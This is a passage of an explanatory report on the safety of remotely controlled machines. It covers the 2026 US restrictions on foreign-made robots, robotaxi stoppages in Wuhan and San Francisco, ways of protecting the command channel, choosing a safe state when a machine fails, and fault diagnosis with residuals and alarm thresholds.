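Ruter kept the Yutong buses and their updates. The buses' critical systems have only one connection to the outside, which makes them easy to isolate. Ruter is adding a delay so that it can inspect each update before it reaches a bus. It is also developing firewalls and tightening its purchasing requirements. It expects the next generation of buses to be harder to secure because their systems will be more closely integrated.

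### When makers have switched products off

Manufacturers have disabled products that people had already bought and installed. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November. It could not determine how many. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes use. The incident led to a commercial dispute between Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, and the American supplier Sol-Ark. There is no public evidence that a government ordered the shutdown.

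In May 2016, Nest shut down the servers behind the Revolv hub, a $300 device for controlling lights and other home equipment, after buying the company that made it. The hubs stopped working, although nothing in them had broken. A year later, the maker of a connected garage door opener called Garadget cut off a customer who had complained angrily online.

These cases were much smaller than what national-security agencies fear, but they are better documented. They also show that a maker can leave an owner without a working device without meaning any harm, because it has lost interest in an old product or fallen out with a distributor. The Videostrong TV boxes remain the worst case of deliberate abuse by a maker. A foreign government could use a maker's channel to stop robots or buses, but there is no known case of this so far.

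### The American restrictions of July 2026

In response to that capability, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national-security risk on 28 July 2026. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before sale in the United States. New models on the list cannot get that approval, so companies cannot import or sell them.

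The restrictions cover mobile ground robots that work at a distance from a human operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station, and contain sensors, a network connection and control software. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists warehouse robots, delivery robots and humanoids as examples. Robot vacuums and lawn mowers can also qualify. The restrictions do not cover fixed industrial arms, cars, drones or medical devices.

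The FCC's stated reasons for restricting foreign-made robots concern both security and supply. Its *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a determination by a group of government agencies that hostile actors could use the robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer" them, and that relying on foreign robots makes the country's supply chain vulnerable. A parallel determination on inverters, which the FCC restricted on the same day, warns that foreign firms could turn them off.

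The determination on robots also cites three incidents, which K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) summarises: the Go1's hidden service, the wireless flaw in Unitree's later robots and the exposure of thousands of home robots in early 2026. These incidents are evidence of what an attacker could do, but none is a known case of a foreign government doing it.

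There are several ways around the ban:

- Owners can keep the robots they have, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier. A FCC (2026) fact sheet adds that the ban does not affect federal agencies' purchases.
- A robot does not count as foreign if its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. For a robot with $20,000 of components, that means more than $13,000 of American parts now and more than $15,000 later.
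- The Department of War can approve a foreign robot individually, but manufacturers must apply by 1 January 2028 and submit plans for moving production to the United States.

FCC rules forbid changes to listed equipment, so software updates needed a waiver. Without one, Sidley notes, robots already in use could not have received even a security patch. The FCC's waiver lasts until at least January 2029 and covers updates that reduce harm to consumers. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026) interprets this as recognition that these robots would otherwise be more vulnerable to attack. The update channel that worried the agencies therefore has to stay open on every robot already sold. Hardware changes need separate permission. The FCC granted the first such waiver in October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.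 It went to Intel for its foreign-made factory robots, TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports.

Many in the robotics industry objected to the FCC's limits on imported robots. Erik Nieves, who runs Plus One Robotics, told Manufacturing Dive that he had expected limits on Chinese robots but was surprised that the ban also covered robots from Japan, Germany and South Korea. Demaitre (2026), in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*, quotes the consultant Georg Stieler, who warns that startups and researchers will lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. The market researcher Rueben Scriven adds that the ban may hinder American companies that want to manufacture abroad. IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports that others see the ban as "market protectionism".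 China retaliated by sanctioning several American companies and tightening controls on its drone exports.

The ban has supporters in the industry too. Evan Beard, whose company Standard Bots makes robot arms in the United States, wants it to cover foreign arms as well. Emerson Alden, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the stronger argument that the government acted before foreign robots became as embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment once did in telephone networks. Alden acknowledges that the measure is also industrial policy.

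Acting early makes sense if replacing the robots later would be very expensive. But the rule is poorly suited to preventing remote control, because it depends on where a company builds a robot and not on who can send it commands. The list leaves out a robot assembled in Ohio from mostly American parts, even if it runs foreign software and receives commands from a foreign server, but includes a German robot that connects only to its owner's local network.

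### Protecting the command channel

Engineers can deal with the channel more directly, though every method has a cost.

If remote commands can only add restrictions, an intruder can't drive a robot into anyone, but a supervisor can't remotely move a stuck robot away from a fire exit either. An intruder can still stop the work. If staff check each of the 100 robots for two minutes and release them one at a time, a single false fleet stop loses about 168 of the shift's 1,000 robot-hours. An intruder who triggers a new stop as soon as the last robot is back can fit three into the ten-hour shift and halve the warehouse's output. Repeating the stop every few minutes would prevent nearly all work.

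The intruder may not need to send a command. Robots that stop when they miss heartbeats will also stop if someone jams the Wi-Fi. Making them ignore missing heartbeats would be worse, because jamming would then block a genuine stop command. But a jammer has to be near the building, so it cannot reach 500 warehouses at once.

With authentication, a robot obeys a command only after checking its digital signature to confirm that the sender had the right key. Each command also carries a number that the robot accepts only once, so that an intruder can't reuse a recorded command. But keys expire and get lost, so an administrative mistake could make a robot ignore a real stop command. A designer can require less proof for a stop than for a restart, but this makes sabotage easier. The DJI case shows that the server must check which machines a sender may control, as well as who the sender is. These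 checks don't protect an owner from the manufacturer, because its commands carry a valid signature.

If safety functions and ordinary data ran on separate networks, someone who broke into the warehouse's office computers could not reach the stopping circuits from there. A link whose hardware passes data only outward can still send diagnostic results. Staff then have to install updates by hand, which takes nearly 17 hours for the fleet at ten minutes per robot. Mobile robots need radio for both networks, so jamming can affect both.

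Local confirmation requires someone on site to approve a change before it takes effect. It would let an owner refuse a command to disable an inverter, and Ruter's delay on updates works in a similar way. However, waiting for approval leaves security holes open, and malware like Mirai can exploit them within hours. Many owners of home devices would never get round to approving changes. Local confirmation is also useless for an urgent remote stop, which has to work when nobody is there.

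Two-person approval prevents an angry employee, or an intruder with one stolen password, from halting a fleet alone. If each of two accounts has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that both are compromised that year is one in 10,000. Most of that benefit disappears if both accounts use the same login system, because one breach could compromise both. The second approval also takes time. If it takes three minutes, the 100 robots together travel 27 kilometres before they stop. A reasonable compromise is to let one supervisor stop up to ten robots alone and require a second supervisor's approval for more. The limit has to apply over a set period, such as an hour, or an intruder could stop all 100 robots in batches of ten.

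Machines should keep a log, readable by the owner, of who connected, what they looked at and what they changed. With such a log, a G1's owner could have discovered the robot's regular transmissions without hiring security researchers. The owner needs a copy stored where an intruder on the machine can't delete it. Someone also has to read the logs, and they can reveal much about where employees were and when. Logs help only after the first misuse.

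Finally, a product can be designed to work without the maker's server. If the Revolv hub could have run from a computer in the house, it would have kept working after Nest stopped supporting it. But the owner would then have to maintain that computer, and the maker would lose the data that reveals faults across many machines. A sensible minimum is that basic functions keep working locally, even if extras depend on the server.

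### Who may hold a remote stop

The company operating the machines has the strongest claim to a remote stop. It knows the site, is responsible for the people there, and loses money if it stops the robots needlessly. The objection justifies requiring separate keys for each site and a second approval for large stops, but not taking the remote stop away from the company.

A manufacturer has a weaker claim, but it may be the first to learn that a new software version makes robots brake badly, and it needs some way to act on this. It can send each operator a warning and a recommended speed limit, which the operator's own server applies automatically if the operator agreed in advance. Automatic security updates from the maker are still worth having for home devices that nobody supervises, provided the maker cannot use them to disable basic functions and the owner can block them. The law could help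 by making those who hold keys responsible for them. MLT Aikins' *Connected robots, connected risk* (2026) notes that increasing attacks on robot controllers and cloud platforms raise the question of who is liable when someone compromises an autonomous system. The EU requirement to protect safety software against corruption covers part of the problem.

Governments usually don't need their own key to shut machines down remotely. They can order an operator or manufacturer to stop its machines, and they seized botnets in 2026 without needing a built-in switch in each device. An order is slower than a remote shutdown, and a hostile manufacturer may ignore it, but a government key to every fleet in a country would be the most valuable key an attacker could steal.

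The objection rules out hidden access of any kind, even for maintenance. It also rules out channels that let a maker or government drive or disable a machine without its owner's knowledge, and single credentials that reach every customer's machines. Diagnostics, updates and the operator's own stop are still justified under the restrictions above. How strict those restrictions should be depends on what a false stop would do. In the warehouse it would mostly cost money, but on a bus in a tunnel, or across inverters that supply much of a region's electricity, it could endanger people.

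## Does stopping make a machine safe?

A bus that stops in a tunnel can endanger its passengers, whether an intruder stopped it or its own diagnostics did. The four groups, which differ over where protection should sit, disagree first about whether a machine should stop by default when it or its link fails. Functional-safety engineers usually think it should, while runtime-assurance researchers also accept other fallbacks. Fleet operators count on a remote supervisor to get a stopped machine moving again, so an unnecessary stop can seem minor to them. Critics of remote control reply that if a machine stops whenever it loses its link, anyone who can break the link can stop it.

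The safe state for a driverless car is usually called a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for the stable, stopped condition a car is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A car parked at the kerb fits that description, and arguably so does one stopped in the fast lane.

### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

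At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving calls about driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put their number at 100 or more. The cars stopped in the road instead of pulling over, and Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) describes some standing in the fast lanes of expressways with traffic passing on both sides.

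The robotaxis' doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic and called the police. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026) quotes a passenger who spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass among dump trucks. The company cancelled the order while the passenger was still there.

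Passengers' accounts of the emergency button differ. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger saw an on-screen message that help would come in five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the button and reached an agent within seconds. Another passenger said the system ended the call every time they pressed the button, and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). Both accounts can be true, because a help line with enough capacity for one stuck car may be unable to help most callers when 100 cars stop at once.

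Police said that nobody was hurt, which owed a good deal to luck. WIRED found evidence of at least three collisions, according to Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*. One driver hit a stopped robotaxi after the car in front suddenly changed lanes to avoid it. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres per hour who first sees an obstacle 40 metres ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared would still hit it at about 72 kilometres per hour. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that another driver wrecked the front of a car on an elevated road, and that the authorities ruled that both sides shared liability.

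ChinaEVHome also reported that the cars were running normally again by morning, but Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. The suspension lasted about four months, until early August, when users could again call cars in three outlying districts. FintecDaily found that people in one of those districts waited a long time without getting a ride. It is unclear how fully the service has returned. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, reports that in November local officials were still describing road tests in preparation for a phased return to commercial service.

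Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have published a cause. Police suspected a system failure, and customer service staff blamed network abnormalities, according to EVMagz. A city transport official promised on 2 April to make the findings public. In May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors only of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated that losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers had triggered a "minimal risk" stop in the cars, but named no source. Apollo Go had still not explained the failure by 5 September, FintecDaily noted.

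Whether the cars should have stopped depends on the cause, which has not been explained. If only the link failed, the cars could still detect the road and steer, so they could have driven to the next exit, and a rule that stopped them at once was a bad rule. If the fault disabled the driving software itself, for example through a bad message that the server sent to every car, stopping in the lane may have been the best response left. Press reports point to a lost link, but the simultaneous timing fits a bad message equally well.

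### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before a car crosses. The power cut caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers.

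Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A small rise in the share of cars that need help can overwhelm such a team. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a junction where the traffic lights are out every four minutes, or 250 a minute in all, and each confirmation from an operator takes two minutes. If cars request confirmation at one junction in ten, 50 operators can keep up. If they request it at one in five, 100 operators are needed. With 70, the queue grows by about 15 cars a minute at first, and each waiting car may be blocking others.

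Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Staff, tow trucks or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. In January, a Waymo representative had told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. That description is accurate as a count, but it leaves out how serious the delays were.

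SFCTA reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the local fleet at about 1,000, so SFCTA may have counted stoppages, including repeated ones by the same car. KQED describes the stoppages as lasting two minutes or more.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition also needs a lower limit on what counts as safe enough. If a car waits for help in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify it as SAE level 3,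 which relies on a person as backup, rather than level 4, which requires the system to reach a minimal risk condition unaided.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less delay. This moves a decision from the remote worker back to the car, which will shorten the queue in the next power cut but relies more heavily on the car to determine whether a junction is clear.

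### When pulling over does the damage

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 suggests that a car in trouble should stay where it is, whereas the other examples from Wuhan and San Francisco suggest that it should get out of the way. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Although she was under the car, its software classified the impact as a blow from the side and began to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month so that they would stay where they were after such a collision.

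Which error is worse depends on the place. Suppose that stopping in the lane does an average harm of *h*, that a successful pull-over does none, and that a botched one does a larger harm of *H*. If the manoeuvre succeeds with probability *p*, pulling over is better when

(1 − *p*)*H* < *h*, or *p* > 1 − *h*/*H*.

On a quiet street, a stopped car is a nuisance, but a botched pull-over might be 1,000 times as harmful as staying put, so the car should pull over only if it is more than 99.9% likely to succeed. On an expressway, other cars may run into the stopped car at 72 kilometres per hour. A botched pull-over there might be only ten times as harmful as staying put, so a 90% chance of success is enough.

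The formula alone would not have saved the pedestrian, because the software has to estimate *p* from the same sensors and classifications that may have gone wrong. Software that had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact would have put *p* close to 100%. Here it works better to simply keep the car still after any impact until something independent of the first classification, such as a remote worker with a camera image, has ruled out that a person is underneath.

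### The record of cautious stopping

Waymo's cars stop when their software is unsure, and their crash statistics are the best evidence for a cautious default. According to KQED, the company says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. Information Age reports Waymo's figures over more than 200 million kilometres up to September 2025 as 81% fewer crashes with any injury and 90% fewer with serious injuries.

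Waymo's statistics do not isolate the effect of stopping, though. They count crashes, so they leave out harms such as a delayed ambulance, and averages over years of ordinary driving are a poor guide to the rare evening when a whole fleet stops. The figures could all be accurate, and it could still have been wrong for Waymo's cars to wait in junctions on 20 December.

Pausing a service is easier to defend than freezing the cars. As the power cut went on, Waymo stopped offering rides, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in groups. The company said most passengers completed their trips. Gioino reports that Waymo also suspended service in central Los Angeles in June 2025, after protesters had burned at least six of its cars, and paused it again during later protests. No one can know how many more cars would otherwise have burned or blocked a street, but the pause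 kept empty cars away from crowds with little disruption to anyone except the company and its customers. An orderly pause needs working cars, a working link and free parking spaces, which supports Koopman's view that the company should order it early.

Stopping is still the right response for many machines. Benjumea and colleagues' nuclear inspection robot, for example, works away from people and traffic, so stopping it usually does little harm.

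### Machines that have to keep working

A fail-safe machine moves to a safe state when something in it fails. A fail-operational machine continues after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance, because losing its function would be dangerous. Continuing takes more hardware than stopping. A disagreement between two channels is enough to trigger a stop, but to continue, the machine needs a third channel that can outvote the faulty one, or self-tests that can identify which channel is faulty.

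A backup needs to be more reliable if it has to run for longer. A backup controller that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a one in 600,000 chance of failing while it drives a car for 60 seconds to the next exit. If the same controller has to run a patient's ventilator for two weeks, the chance is about one in 30, so the hospital also needs an alarm and a replacement.

Stopping a humanoid robot can be dangerous because it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. An emergency stop that makes a wheeled warehouse robot safe can make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button. A rigid body 1.7 metres tall, already leaning five degrees, takes about 1.2 seconds to fall over, and its top hits the floor at roughly 7 metres per second. A real robot's knees would fold, which would change the fall but not prevent it.

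A better response is for the robot to kneel or sit under power and then cut its motors, much like a category 1 stop. Suppose kneeling takes 1.5 seconds. A picker walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres in that time, and the robot could fall another 1.7 metres in her direction if the manoeuvre fails. The robot should therefore start kneeling when she is about 4 metres away. But kneeling needs working sensors, motors and balance software. For a fault in any of those, the designer can only make the fall less harmful, with a lighter body, joint brakes that slow the collapse, and a marked area that people stay out of.

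A drone that loses all power at a height of 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later at more than 100 kilometres per hour, if air resistance is ignored. A drone that loses only its communication link can hover, fly home or land on the spot. Hovering drains the battery, so the drone must eventually fly home or land. Flying home requires a working position signal and enough charge, and landing on the spot requires clear ground below.

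Whether stopping is safe varies even among medical devices. The safe state for the Therac-25 radiation machine was simply having the beam off. A ventilator, however, has to keep the patient breathing while it sounds an alarm and nurses fetch a hand-operated bag. Stopping an insulin pump protects the user from an overdose but is safe only for a limited time, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can become dangerously ill. Some pacemakers switch to a basic, fixed mode of pacing when their main software fails, much like a Simplex system.

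### Many machines stopping at once

A response that is safe when one machine does it can be dangerous when 1,000 machines do it. In a hypothetical city with 10,000 blocks of street, one robotaxi that blocks a random block has a 0.2% chance of being on an ambulance's 20-block route. If it is, the ambulance driver can take the next street unless a second vehicle blocks that one too.

| Robotaxis blocking a street | Chance that the route is blocked | Chance that an equally long detour is blocked too |
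|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | None |
| 100 | 18% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 75% |

In the table, the cars are assumed to stop at random places and block the street completely. Many stalled cars leave room to pass, which lowers the risk. But stalled cars also cluster at busy junctions, which ambulances also use.

Stopped machines can also block one another, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in images from San Francisco. To clear such a jam, remote staff have to move the cars in the right order, which is hard if the software treats each car's request as a separate case. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Retrieving cars by hand is even slower. If each of five crews needs 30 minutes per car, collecting 63 cars would take more than six hours.

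### How to choose a safe state

Designers can prepare for most of these situations before a machine enters service. They start by listing the contexts in which it might fail: where it is, what it is doing, who is nearby and which part has stopped working. For each context, they rank the possible responses by the harm each would do, then rule out any that depend on something the fault may have disabled.

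| Response | What must still work | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits, such as a lower speed | Sensors, control software and power, but not necessarily the link | The fault is in the sensors or the software |
| Leave the lane or aisle, then stop | All of the above, plus a map and a free space | Someone may be under or against the machine |
| Stop at once and stay powered | Motor control and brakes | The machine is in fast traffic, a tunnel or an escape route |
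| Cut the power | A relay and a brake that closes by itself | The machine balances, flies or keeps someone alive |

Responses further down the table need fewer working parts. The machine should start with the least harmful response it can still carry out and move down if that one fails or takes too long. A robotaxi that loses its link on an expressway might have 60 seconds to reach an exit before it stops where it is. A robotaxi that has just hit something unidentified should go straight to the response in the third row and keep to it.

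The last step is to assume that every machine in the fleet does the same thing at the same moment. If all the cars on an expressway head for the same exit, or 100 drones fly home at the same height, a response that works for one machine creates a new hazard. Designers can spread the machines out by assigning different parking places or altitudes in advance, since the server that normally coordinates them may have failed. Because many machines may stop at once, the plan also has to include enough people to answer calls and collect them.

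The ranking depends on judgements about harm, and a company may overlook harm to people who are not its customers. A fire chief would probably have ranked waiting in the junction for an answer lower than Waymo did. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads.

### A warehouse robot in a fire exit

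Suppose robot 37 loses its network link while passing in front of a fire exit. The robot is 0.8 metres wide and the door is 1.2 metres wide, so stopping there leaves a gap of 0.4 metres. This is normally harmless, but it could trap people in a fire, and the lost link may be the first sign of a fire that has reached the Wi-Fi equipment. No supervisor can drive the robot away without the link, so it has to clear the exit by itself, under a rule its designers approved beforehand.

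What it should do depends on which parts still work:

- If only the link has failed, the robot continues at 0.3 metres per second until it is clear of the door. Two metres take about seven seconds. Its scanner and stopping circuit stay active, and at that speed it can stop within 6 centimetres.
- If the scanner has failed, the robot can't tell whether someone is in front of it, so it stops. A handle that releases the brake lets one person push it aside, which works on a level floor but not on a ramp.
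- If someone has pressed the emergency stop, or the bumper has registered a contact, the robot stays where it is until a person releases it, because somebody may be caught against it.
- If the battery is overheating, the robot clears the exit and then stops away from shelves and other robots, since it may itself be the fire.

If all 100 robots lose the link at once and each spends 4% of its working time on escape routes, an immediate stop leaves an average of four robots on those routes, and the chance that every route is clear is less than 2%. If the robots first drive clear and this works 99% of the time, a robot remains on an escape route in about one stoppage in 25. Better route planning helps as much as better software. If the robots spent only 0.1% of their time on escape routes and also drove clear, they would block a route about once in 1,000 stoppages.

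To limit the time a robot spends in front of an exit, designers can borrow a rule from busy road junctions and let the robot enter that area only if there is room for it on the far side. The same rule should apply under fire doors, because a robot stopped there would prevent the door from closing. Staff can test this by switching off the Wi-Fi during a fire drill and counting the robots that obstruct their way out.

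## Can diagnostics find the fault in time?

The rules for robot 37 in front of the fire exit work only if its diagnostics can distinguish a lost link from a dead scanner or an overheating battery. The four groups disagree about how far to rely on diagnostics. Functional-safety engineers trust self-tests to find broken hardware, and use diagnostic coverage to measure how much of it the tests find. Runtime-assurance researchers try to manage without a diagnosis, as Auto GCAS did when it rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot. Fleet operators expect to find faults by comparing many machines and having a person judge the doubtful cases. Critics of remote control want the diagnostic results to go to the owner, although the owner may have nobody to read them.

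Diagnostics have to detect a fault early enough for the device to respond before the fault causes harm, and the time available varies. A robot two metres from a picker must begin braking within 0.83 seconds, while a slowly wearing brake may leave weeks to respond. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) includes such a deadline in its definition of an alarm. If a device can run on its battery after its power supply fails, the alarm has to come before the battery runs out.

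### Two faults with the same readings

Some faults leave no trace in the available measurements, so even good software can't detect them from those measurements. In 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues formalised this problem for discrete-event systems, which move between distinct states such as "pump on" and "valve closed". They call such a system diagnosable if an observer can detect every fault within a finite delay from observable events alone.

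Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, illustrate this with a simple heating and cooling system. It has a pump, a valve, a controller, and sensors for pressure and flow. Some of its states give these readings:

| State of the system | Pressure | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on, valve open | Yes | Yes |
| Pump on, valve stuck closed | Yes | No |
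| Pump stuck on, valve closed normally | Yes | No |
| Pump off, valve closed normally | No | No |
| Pump off, valve stuck open | No | No |

Pressure without flow can mean a stuck valve or a stuck pump. If the controller has ordered the pump to stop, the pump is at fault, and if it has ordered the valve to open, the valve is at fault. A monitor that receives the sensor readings but not the controller's commands cannot distinguish the two faults.

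While the pump is off, a stuck valve gives the same readings as a healthy one, so even the commands don't help. Sampath and colleagues therefore also define a weaker form of diagnosability, which requires detection only after an event that uses the faulty part. Designers can ensure that such events happen often enough by operating rarely used parts on a schedule, for the same reason that functional-safety engineers test relays every month.

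Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, writes diagnosability in the temporal logic that some runtime monitors use. With *K* for "the observer knows", the requirement is roughly

*G*(fault → *F* *K*(a fault has occurred)).

Diagnostics may guarantee only that the observer eventually learns of every fault, with no limit on how long that takes. In one of Bollig's examples, every fault leads to a visible change, but the system may look normal for any number of steps first. A warehouse robot's lifting platform can break in this way. The next lift will reveal the fault, but that might be in five minutes or after a holiday weekend. For safety, the designer needs a stricter guarantee, which sets a maximum number of steps between a fault and its detection.

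In another of Bollig's systems, a fault suppresses a single signal and everything afterwards looks normal. An observer who counts the steps can still detect the fault from the missing signal, much as a server detects a missing heartbeat.

Detecting a fault is also easier than identifying it. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system diagnosable if an observer can tell that a fault has occurred, and isolatable if the observer can also tell which type. A robot often only needs to detect a fault to stop safely. But in front of the fire exit, it should keep driving if it has lost its link and stop if its scanner has failed, so it also needs to know which fault occurred.

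A controller can hide faults. If robot 37's left motor weakens, a good controller sends it more current and the robot keeps driving straight, so its position readings look normal until the motor reaches its limit. The extra current would reveal the problem if the robot recorded it. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) warns that designing the controller and the diagnostics separately can significantly affect which faults are diagnosable, and proposes designing them together.

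Dowdeswell's doctoral thesis, *Diagnostic Belief-Desire-Intention Agents for Distributed IEC 61499 Fault Diagnosis* (2021), makes a similar case for industrial control systems. Engineers can be ingenious at finding faults by hand, but their methods are slow and scale poorly to large systems spread over many places. Dowdeswell built measuring points into the control software to pass data to programs that search for faults. He tried this approach on a room temperature controller and on protection devices for electricity grids.

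### Residuals and thresholds

For quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or temperature, diagnostics usually rely on residuals. A residual is the difference between what a model of the healthy machine predicts and what the sensors measure. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) uses two, one for the rover's heading and one for its speed.

A healthy warehouse robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Suppose sensor noise, different loads and the floor make the measured value vary with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.05. Even a healthy robot will then show small residuals, so the designer has to choose how large a residual should trigger an alarm. The survey *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) gives the false-alarm rates in the second column below, which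 assume normally distributed noise. The last two columns are for a robot whose worn brake slows it at only 1.4 metres per second squared.

| Threshold | False alarms per stop, healthy brake | Chance that one stop reveals the worn brake | Average number of stops before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 50% | 2 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.3% | 16% | 6 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.01% | 2% | 44 |

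The survey uses "detection probability" to mean the share of healthy readings that fall below the threshold, which is 95.4% at two standard deviations. The term is misleading because the chance of detecting a real fault depends on the size of the fault. At the same threshold, a single stop has only a 50% chance of revealing this worn brake.

Waiting 44 stops for the alarm would do little harm here, since the worn brake adds only about 5 centimetres to the stopping distance. A brake that fails completely produces a huge residual at the next stop, but that is too late to protect anyone standing in front of the robot. To find a sudden failure in time, the robot has to test the brake before relying on it, for example by driving its motors gently against the closed brake at the start of each shift.

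Combining several stops improves the trade-off. Averaging the last 16 stops cuts the random variation to a quarter. A threshold of four of these smaller standard deviations still has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but the worn brake crosses it after about eight stops instead of 44. The survey describes similar detectors that add up squared residuals over a period. Longer periods suppress more noise and reveal smaller faults, but they add delay. Giving recent readings more weight recovers some of the speed.

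Thresholds can also change while the machine runs. The rover's thresholds have a constant part and a part that rises when its commands change quickly. This prevents false alarms when the model is likely to be least accurate. But a fault that appears only in sharp turns may stay below the raised threshold.

Some designers deliberately set thresholds high. *BattBee* (2025), a method for detecting the internal short circuits that can make lithium-ion batteries overheat uncontrollably, uses the highest of several candidate thresholds to reduce false alarms. This may delay the warning and leave people less time to escape a fire.

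### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the warehouse server checks each of the 100 robots once a minute, around the clock. A check on a healthy robot raises a false alarm one time in 1,000. The fleet develops two real faults a day, and the checks catch 95% of them. The server makes 144,000 checks a day, so it raises about 144 false alarms and 1.9 real ones. Only 1.3% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the supervisors spend about 12 hours a day investigating them.

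The check is fairly accurate, and most of its alarms are false only because faults are so rare. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would still leave about eight false alarms for each real one. Designers can do better by asking for more evidence before they involve a person:

| Condition for an alarm | False alarms a day | Real faults reported a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
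| One bad check | 144 | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Two bad checks in a row, if errors are independent | 0.14 | 1.9 | 93% |
| Two bad checks in a row, if errors come in bursts | 72 | 1.9 | 2.6% |
| One bad check, confirmed by a second signal | 1.4 | 1.7 | 54% |

A persistence check, which waits for a second bad result, depends on errors being independent, just as waiting for several missed heartbeats does. A robot that gives a bad reading because of bright sunlight may still be in the sun a minute later. If half of all false readings repeat at the next check, as in the third row, most of the benefit disappears. Waiting also adds a minute, during which a moving robot travels 90 metres. That delay hardly matters for a worn bearing, and a check made once a minute could not prevent a collision even without the delay.

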